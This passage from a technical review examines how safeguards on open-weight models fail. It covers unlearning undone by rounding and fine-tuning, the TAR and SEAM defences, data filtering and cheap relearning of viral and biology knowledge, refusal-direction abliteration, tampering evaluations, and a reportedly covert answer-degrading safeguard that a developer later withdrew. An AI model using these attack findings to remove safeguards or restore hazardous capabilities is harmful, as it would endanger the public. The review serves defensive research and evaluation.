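Developers usually train with 32 bits per weight and release the model with 16, in a format called bf16 that keeps between two and three significant digits. Converting a weight *w* to bf16 wipes out any small enough change Δ*w*. According to Proud and Fram, the change disappears when

$$|\Delta w|<2^{\lfloor\log_2|w|\rfloor-8}$$

which is about 0.2–0.4% of the weight. For a weight of 0.0123 the limit is about 0.00003. A change of 0.00001 vanishes and the released weight is exactly what it was before unlearning, while a change of 0.0001 survives.

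Unlearning methods that try to avoid collateral damage make small changes, so they are the most exposed to rounding. In early runs with two such methods, the drop in the model's ability to predict correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times larger during training than in the saved 16-bit copy. A developer who tested only the training version would have greatly overestimated the strength of the edit users got. A follow-up across four methods was inconclusive. Coarser rounding may be worse. Proud and Fram cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which compressing a model to four bits restored unlearned information. People often compress open models to run them on ordinary computers, so some users could undo an edit accidentally.

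Rounding can also erase an attacker's changes. When a model was trained to recover Perl using eight examples and very small training steps, rounding to 16 bits removed about 82% of the effect, although the margin of error was wide. With steps ten times larger, almost all of the effect remained. Attackers choose their own step size, so rounding gives no real protection.

Proud and Fram thought that locating the weights responsible for a skill before editing them might make the edits work better. Four methods of locating them gave no clear improvement. One of the four, PISCES, did produce models that resisted recovery better than models edited with RMU. But some models resisted just as well when the same kind of edit was made at random locations, so the resistance may have had nothing to do with finding the right weights.

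They conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". The evidence supports this for the methods they tried, because a developer needs a method that works and they found none. The conclusion is weaker as a prediction about large models, since they tested no models above 8 billion parameters and no dangerous subjects. Someone may also find a better method, and several groups have tried to build tamper resistance into training itself.

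### Training against simulated attackers

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the developer attack the model during training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. In each round the developer fine-tunes the model for a few steps on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. With the retain term included, training minimises

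$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where *a* is a simulated attack from the set *A*train, *a*(*θ*) is the model after that attack, and *λ* sets the weight on ordinary skills.

This formula averages over the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, whereas the budgeted definition of removal takes the worst case. In the version that Kuo and colleagues trained, the simulated attacks lasted 4 to 16 steps, but a real attack can last for thousands. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection, and Kuo and colleagues cite it as showing that simple variations in fine-tuning can defeat such defences. Łucki and colleagues likewise say that TAR can stop some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others.

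A later defence, SEAM, tries to make a model much less useful if an attacker trains it to be harmful. Training moves weights along a gradient, the direction that improves performance on a task fastest. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Training the model on harmful tasks then makes it worse at ordinary ones.

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 8B against two attacks that involve no training. The first, which starts the model's reply with a few agreeable words, had little effect. On one benchmark, it raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 2% to 6% for SEAM and from 5% to 9% for TAR. The second edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal, and it raised the share to 73% for SEAM and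 26% for TAR. The 73% and 26% figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the share was 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR.

TAR looks much stronger than SEAM here, but it lowered the model's score on the general exam from 68.0% to 47.4%, whereas the score with SEAM was 63.0%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being worse at answering questions of any kind, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much general ability.

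These experiments tested whether models would keep refusing. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful, and nobody checked whether the information in it was correct. So they are good evidence against relying on TAR or SEAM to keep refusals in place, but they don't show how well either would protect a model whose developer had tried to remove the knowledge. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that simulates the refusal edit during training. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and of the refusal edit to 67%, which are still far too high for a safety case.

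### Changes that are slower to reverse

The most promising reply to these results comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who set out to explain why recovery is so fast. A model's representations vary much more in some directions than in others. The few directions with the most variation are the dominant components, and the many with little are the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along component *k* after *T* steps is roughly

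$$1-e^{-b\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where *σ_k*² is the variation along that component and *b* is a constant. Suppose one component varies 100 times as much as another. By the time the attacker has reversed 99% of the change along the first, only about 4.5% of the change along the second has gone.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the representations before it calculates the forget term, so that training has to make its changes elsewhere. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, on a smaller set of WMDP questions. MCU works as an addition to other methods. One of these, MLP Breaking, trains parts of the network that are thought to store facts to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. Another, called CIR, was proposed by Sondej and Yang in 2025 and filters widely shared patterns out of each training update. These are the results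 for biology, where the original model scored 64.0% and had a general exam score of 65.1%:

| Method | After unlearning | After training on T | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row differs greatly from any 2024 result. After the attack, the model still scored close to random guessing, and it had lost almost none of its general ability. But adding MCU to plain RMU made little difference, and most of the improvement to MLP Breaking came from CIR. The test set V had only about 29 biology questions, so a three-point gap between the last two rows could be partly chance. In cybersecurity, a rival addition to CIR did better than MCU, with the model scoring 28.5% after the attack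 compared with 31.6% for MCU.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack designed against their own defence. They gave the attacker the original model and trained the unlearned model to copy the original's internal signals on T. The biology score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. The test is demanding because it assumes access to the original model, which would make attacking the unlearned one unnecessary.

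The experiments did not test jailbreaks or compression to fewer bits, which the paper lists as gaps. Both attacks also trained only on T, a small set of facts, whereas a real attacker could use thousands of biology papers. The developer in these experiments knew exactly which facts the test would cover, because the forget set consisted of short sentences written from the test questions. A developer who wants to remove a whole field has to find all the relevant facts first. The results are encouraging for removing a known list of facts, but they don't yet show that unlearning can remove a dangerous skill.

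### What a fine-tuning test can establish

Fast recovery is strong evidence that a capability was only suppressed, if the training could not have taught it. Deeb and Roger met this condition by keeping T and V independent, and Łucki and colleagues met it by training on harmless text.

Slow recovery is much weaker evidence of absence, because a defence may block one kind of attack and leave the capability intact. Deeb and Roger warned of this in 2024, after researchers had begun designing defences specifically to slow fine-tuning. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% to 50%, but removing the refusal direction from the same kind of model, with no training, succeeded 83% of the time.

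A developer who reports that an attack needed 10,000 examples has therefore measured how hard that one attack is. To call the capability absent in the sense defined earlier, the developer would also have to try other attacks and compare the results with a model that never learned the subject. Unlearning is attractive mainly when no such model exists, because it lets the developer avoid the expense of training one.

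## Knowledge left out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. A model trained on well-filtered data never acquires the dangerous knowledge, so attackers have nothing to uncover. Unlearning, by contrast, has to undo or block knowledge that the weights already encode.

By the standard given earlier, a perfectly filtered model lacks the capability. But real filters miss some material, and teaching a capable model one more subject may take few resources. A developer therefore has to find out how much the model learned despite the filter and what resources it would take to teach it the rest.

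### Sorting the documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. They had a language model compile a list of 6,178 specialist terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, and a simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main data contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which scored how likely each document was to cover the dangerous material. The classifier rejected anything that scored above about 1%. Building and running the two stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

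The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but on a realistic mix of web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. It includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", so a textbook chapter on immunity could easily contain two of them. The 2% it missed could also matter, because if the training data held a million relevant documents, about 18,000 would get through.

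Dangerous material can also sit in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless page, and a model can still learn from it. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up some basic French from English web pages that quoted the occasional French phrase. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. A classifier labels each token, and training either ignores the flagged ones or replaces them with a blank marker. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

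The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. This is good evidence that much of what gets past a document filter is in scattered passages, although the model is small by current standards.

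### What the Deep Ignorance models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a final phase with more scientific text. Their strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept such documents if the classifier cleared them, and removed 5.0%.

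| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, harder subset | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General exam (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filters reduced the model's score to roughly the guessing rate of 25% when it could not compare the four options, but it kept about half of its margin over guessing when it could. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining margin comes from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test. That seems plausible, but it leaves some doubt about whether the model lacked all the knowledge the filters were meant to keep out.

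The unfiltered model was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full biology test, where current open models score above 85%, so the filter had fairly little to prevent. Anthropic tried filtering out data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the guessing baseline, so most of the measured ability apparently survived.

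O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models, first by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text, since even harmless training can undo unlearning. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text. The filtered models' scores didn't change, which is strong evidence that the filter had not merely hidden the knowledge.

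The main attack trained the models on the dangerous subject itself. It ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from 24,453 biology papers, far longer than earlier tests of this kind. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The best earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. The paper calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of training and predicts that other attacks would work better. The filtered model can also use dangerous documents in its prompt.

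Filtering seems to work on facts but much less well on tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can emerge from almost anything.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

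A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of these chains. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Developers usually release the models with open weights, and their standard safeguard is to filter viruses out of the training data. In October 2026, researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere tested how well this safeguard works.

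Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with the design of a widely used family called ESM-2. They compared filters that fit inside one another:

| What the filter removes | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.8% |
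| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

The damage grew with model size because larger models would otherwise have learned more about viruses. One test measured how well a model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

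That average combines very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the drop in the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences. For the influenza family, the correlation with laboratory results fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so filtering had the most room to lower performance there. An average score across viruses is therefore weak evidence about any particular pathogen.

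Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, for up to 5,000 steps. This restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. It made the models slightly worse on other proteins, by less than a tenth of what they regained on viral proteins.

### What recovery costs in dollars

The most expensive recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations. The range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model at only four points during fine-tuning. An H100, a chip commonly used for training, performs at most 989 trillion calculations a second at the precision they used. They assume that a real run reaches 34% of that speed:

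$$0.34\times989\times10^{12}\times3600\;\approx\;1.21\times10^{18}\ \text{calculations per hour}$$

So 14 exaFLOPs take 14 ÷ 1.21 = 11.6 hours on one chip, and 24 take 19.8 hours. Renting an H100 costs about $4 an hour, which makes the bill $46 to $79. (Maiwald and colleagues give $47 to $79, presumably from unrounded figures.)

That price is for the hardest group to restore, viruses that infect bacteria and viruses that nobody has classified. More dangerous groups cost less. In the 650-million-parameter model, proteins from pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6, compared with $14 to $15 for the hardest group. Restoring the largest model's average score at predicting mutations in viral proteins cost $16 to $23.

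Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten hours on a single H200, a similar chip that rents for $5 an hour, and conclude that anyone could reverse the filter for less than $100. Their arithmetic is sound, since training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. The run therefore needed 6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million calculations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs, which does take about ten hours. But after that run the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one, so the roughly $50 it cost paid for only a partial recovery. The cost of a full recovery is unknown.

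O'Brien and colleagues' filter was more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards, but an attack on it still cost only about $50 because the earlier safeguards were so cheap to break. If 10,000 steps cost $50, 300 steps cost $1.50. A thirtyfold increase in cost is a real engineering achievement, but $50 would hardly deter even the poorest attackers described earlier, novices with budgets of $1,000 or $30,000. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more.

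The attack is cheap mainly because the developer has already paid for the rest of the model's training, including English and basic biology, and the attacker only has to add virology. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took 15,632 H100 hours, or about $63,000 at the same rate of $4 an hour. The attack used 0.04% as many calculations.

The dollar figures cover computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues also had advantages that an outsider would lack. They fine-tuned on exactly the proteins they had removed, they knew how the model had been trained, and they could tell when recovery was complete by comparing against an unfiltered model. An outsider may also need several attempts, although twenty failed runs at $79 each would add only about $1,600. Some people don't know how to fine-tune a model. But Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack,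 and there may be cheaper ones.

### Making a model harder to teach

If a model can relearn the omitted knowledge with little training, a developer could try to make relearning harder. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data. This seemed to slow relearning a little, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology still helped them guess.

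Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success in November with a simpler method. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of these documents, which made it worse at predicting them. The ordinary training in between repaired most of the damage to other subjects.

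To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's predictions of such text up to the level of an unfiltered model. The figures are in millions of tokens:

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
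| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Adding RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, after training raised the number of tokens by only about half. DETER did little harm to the model's general ability, though it hurt performance in biology somewhat more than filtering did.

This result is unusual. If the filtered model stands in for one that never learned medicine, recovering medical knowledge in the DETER model takes about 20 times as much effort as teaching it from scratch.

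The absolute numbers are tiny, however. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens costs about four cents, by the same arithmetic as before. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. They trained each model only once, and medicine is again a stand-in.

Surprisingly, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo a document filter here, while 305 million did not fully undo the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The first result was measured by how well the model predicted medical papers, and the second by its score on a biology exam. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common phrases, which would do little for its exam score. DETER's twentyfold advantage may therefore partly reflect text prediction rather than medical knowledge. On medical questions, the DETER models did remain worse than models with a document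 filter throughout the attacks, but by the end they were no worse than those with a token filter.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Across the studies, filtering reduces knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. Roland and colleagues found this in models of up to 5 billion parameters, both with filtering and with their modules, which imitate filtering. But the amount of training needed to restore that knowledge doesn't depend only on how much is missing, because larger models also learn faster from each example.

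In the protein models, knowledge of the harder-to-restore group of viruses took more compute to recover as the models grew: less than 0.04 exaFLOPs at 35 million parameters, about 0.3 to 0.4 at 150 million, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues note that the share of the original training data needed for recovery also rose with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in language models. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the number of tokens needed to undo a document filter fell slightly with size.

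Some of this conflict comes from differences in how much training data the models got. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Larger language models got more data, roughly 20 tokens per parameter in DETER's case. If recovery always takes about 100,000 tokens, those tokens are a smaller share of a larger training set, even though the attacker's job hasn't changed. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, that share fell about twelvefold while the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by less than a quarter.

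The protein result for the larger model is also less clear than it appears. The 3-billion-parameter model does 4.1 times as many calculations per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1–4.6, so the attacker may have needed more computing for the larger model but no more data.

For large models, the cost of recovering filtered knowledge depends heavily on whether the number of tokens needed grows with model size. As a rough illustration, if a model 100 times larger than the largest protein model needs the same number of tokens, the $79 cost becomes $7,900, which many individuals could pay. If the number of tokens also grows a hundredfold, the cost is $790,000. A developer can't say whether a filter would stop an attacker with $30,000 without knowing which pattern holds at that size.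 None of these studies fine-tuned a filtered model with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Who can get the missing data

O'Brien and colleagues argue that because computing is so cheap, good training data may be the bottleneck for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. That estimate is probably too high for the kind of data they used, because the WMDP budget also covered thousands of questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the documents in the attack were published papers. But truly dangerous knowledge may be in few published papers or none, and collecting it could take rare expertise. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

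For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues accept that most of the relevant data is already public, and conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found some support for controlling data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so training on other viruses did not make up for the loss. Keeping the sequences of a few dangerous families out of public databases might therefore keep models from learning about them. Bloomfield and others have proposed such restrictions.

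When they fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, using data the filter had allowed. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. An attacker may therefore be able to recover part of a missing skill without the forbidden data.

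DNA models also show evidence of leakage. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes humans) from its training data. Scale AI, which studied such models with several universities and safety organisations, warns that harmful knowledge may persist in their hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. If so, the filter missed relevant data or the model inferred some of the missing biology from what remained.

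Filtering creates a security problem because it gathers the dangerous documents an attacker would want into one collection. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the removed data, the model weights and the fine-tuning code. A developer who relies on a filter has to guard the removed documents about as carefully as a hosted model's weights.

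The developer can guard its own copy of the omitted material, but journals, public databases and other laboratories may hold the same material, and nobody can retrieve what people have already downloaded. Another AI model could also write training material that teaches the missing knowledge. If that model is freely available, releasing the filtered model adds little risk, but if access to it is restricted, the safety case for the filtered model depends partly on the other model's safeguards.

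## Changing the signals inside the model

Someone with a copy of an open model can switch off its refusals without further training by changing its internal signals. Researchers use the same kind of change to find out whether an ability is still in a model. For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic also used it as a barrier.

### Adding and removing a direction

Activations are the lists of numbers, described earlier as representations, that a model's layers pass to one another. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Adding a direction to the activations makes the model behave as if more of the concept were present. To remove a direction *r* of length 1 from an activation *x*, one subtracts the part of *x* that lies along it:

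$$x' = x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

Suppose *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (2, 1). The overlap *r*·*x* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the subtraction takes away (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with *r*.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing that direction made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous.

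Editing the model's weights can also make the change permanent, a technique now known as abliteration. The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, while an earlier team needed about $200 to undo a similar model's safety training by fine-tuning. General ability hardly changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 79.9% on the general exam before the edit and 79.8% after it, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell slightly in every model family.

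One of their results shows how easily a developer could misjudge this barrier. With its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), the edited Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of a set of harmful requests. Without the system prompt, which anyone who has the weights can leave out, it complied with 62.9%.

### Spreading refusal out

Later research found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that each had its own direction, but steering along any of them changed behaviour in much the same way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which recognising harm and refusing had separate directions. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from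 refusing.

If refusal is fragile because so much of it depends on one direction, developers could try to spread it across several. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the concentration in a 1-billion-parameter model to repetitive training examples, in which refusals nearly always began the same way. Training with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training several independent directions, each able to trigger a refusal by itself.

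Some of these defences work well against the attack they were built for. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on longer refusals. After the edit, they still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while refusal rates in ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The training lowered scores on the general exam by at most 1.3%. The edited models also became less coherent, which would make them less useful to an attacker.

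A defence that resists one attack may still fail against another. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that representation rerouting resists the removal of one direction but fails when an attacker removes several. Their own defence is designed to make harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would try to find. It had the best average score in a comparison of seven defences against five attacks, on eight models of up to 14 billion parameters. But they did not test it against fine-tuning, which defeated the similar defence in Proud and Fram's experiments within eight steps.

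They also criticise earlier comparisons for using only a harm score. A model that answers every question with gibberish does very well on such a score.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that some newer models were harder to edit in this way than older ones, while others were easier. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, giving the attacker the same search budget each time. After edits that remove directions, the change in remaining refusals from the older model to the newer one ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37. With a newer method that doesn't rely on directions, it ranged from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 34. These figures apply only to that budget, and an attacker who searched longer might do better.

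Young notes that many edited models are already available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### What a restored ability proves

If changing a model's signals restores an ability, the model usually had that ability all along. The small size of the change isn't enough to show this, because even a small change could in principle contain the answers to a test. A direction in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, while the answers to all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP take up only 2,546 bits.

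Arditi and colleagues found the direction using only requests, with no examples of harmful answers. The contents of the replies must therefore have come from the model, not from the direction.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that refusal and knowledge are separate. They rewrote WMDP questions without the answer options and put them to two models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models refused many of these open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice answers were about as accurate on questions they had refused in open form as on the rest. Removing the refusal direction barely changed which letters they chose.

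However, a model that stops refusing may still lack the skill to do the task. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusal raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit revealed little ability that the model had not already shown. A test for a suppressed ability therefore has to check whether the model's answers are correct.

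The edit can also have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models on bets they never refused to make, so removing refusal should have changed nothing. But the edited models bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often in one model family and 7.4 in another. An edited model is good evidence of which capabilities the original contains, but its exact scores may differ from what the original would achieve without refusals.

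The reverse inference is much weaker. If steering fails to restore an ability, the tester may simply have used the wrong direction. A result from Dang and colleagues shows how easy that is. In a space with *d* dimensions, the chance that a random direction overlaps with a given concept's direction by more than *ε* is at most

$$2\,e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With *d* = 4,096 and *ε* = 0.1, the probability is less than three in a billion. Someone who tried a million random directions would almost certainly find nothing, even if the model had the ability.

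Real testers choose directions more cleverly, but they can still miss the ability. It may depend on several directions, or later layers may compensate for the change. In 2025, one form of steering failed on the locked models described earlier, but in 2026 another recovered almost all of their hidden performance. A failed attempt is evidence that an ability is absent only to the extent that the same method reliably finds abilities known to be present in similar models.

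### Tampering as a test

Any single attack can fail, so testers can try many and see what the results have in common. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions from each method and added a public model, for a total of 65. They then used 11 attacks to try to bring the knowledge back. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six were tampering attacks, two on the activations and four on the weights.

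These are WMDP biology scores for the best version from some of the methods:

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting would have looked nearly perfect to a tester who used only prompts, yet tampering restored almost all of the original score. TAR held up best, but it badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

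Fine-tuning was especially effective. It needed at most 16 steps and 128 examples to undo every method that had left the model useful. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The tampering attacks also needed less compute than the best prompt attacks.

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could also reveal vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For each model, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then ran its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65.

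In these experiments, fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because AISI's attack beat it on five of the 65 models. Nearly all of the 65 were snapshots from eight training runs on the same small model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests. Results were similar for nine models trained to refuse, but nine were too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

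### Testing hosted models this way

One objection to tampering tests is that they give the attacker access to the model's activations and weights, which users of a hosted model don't have. The tests could therefore make a well-protected model look dangerous.

Che and colleagues reply that engineers routinely test systems under more stress than they expect in use. A building, for example, has to hold several times its intended load. If a model's knowledge stays hidden even from someone who can rewrite its weights, it will probably stay hidden from someone who can only send it prompts. Outsiders can also sometimes get this deeper access, because weights can leak and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. Earlier researchers had removed GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

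This is a good reply, but it means the test is useful mainly when a model passes. Representation rerouting failed badly under tampering, yet the best prompt attack gained only two points, so failing the test is weak evidence that ordinary users could easily reach the knowledge. Nearly every current model would fail. A developer that already treats its model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, also learns little from confirming that the ability is there. It needs to know how well its classifiers work, which are outside the model.

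The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because attackers can tamper with them. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. *TamperBench* has since collected attacks and defences in one toolkit that measures how harmful a model becomes and how much skill it keeps, which should make such tests easier to compare.

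### Steering as a safeguard

A developer can also steer its own model to make it less capable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was meant to stop people from using the model to build rival frontier models. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt, steering the activations or adding a small fine-tuned component. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5's other new safeguards openly passed the request to an older model.

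Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company, and that one former White House adviser called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had rewritten the system card, and flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

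In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to get right. An attacker can learn from each notice which wording to change, whereas someone who gets a poor answer without a notice may not realise that anything was blocked. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more legitimate work.

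Weakening a model without breaking it was also difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but says the version it launched did not increase the model's apparent distress.

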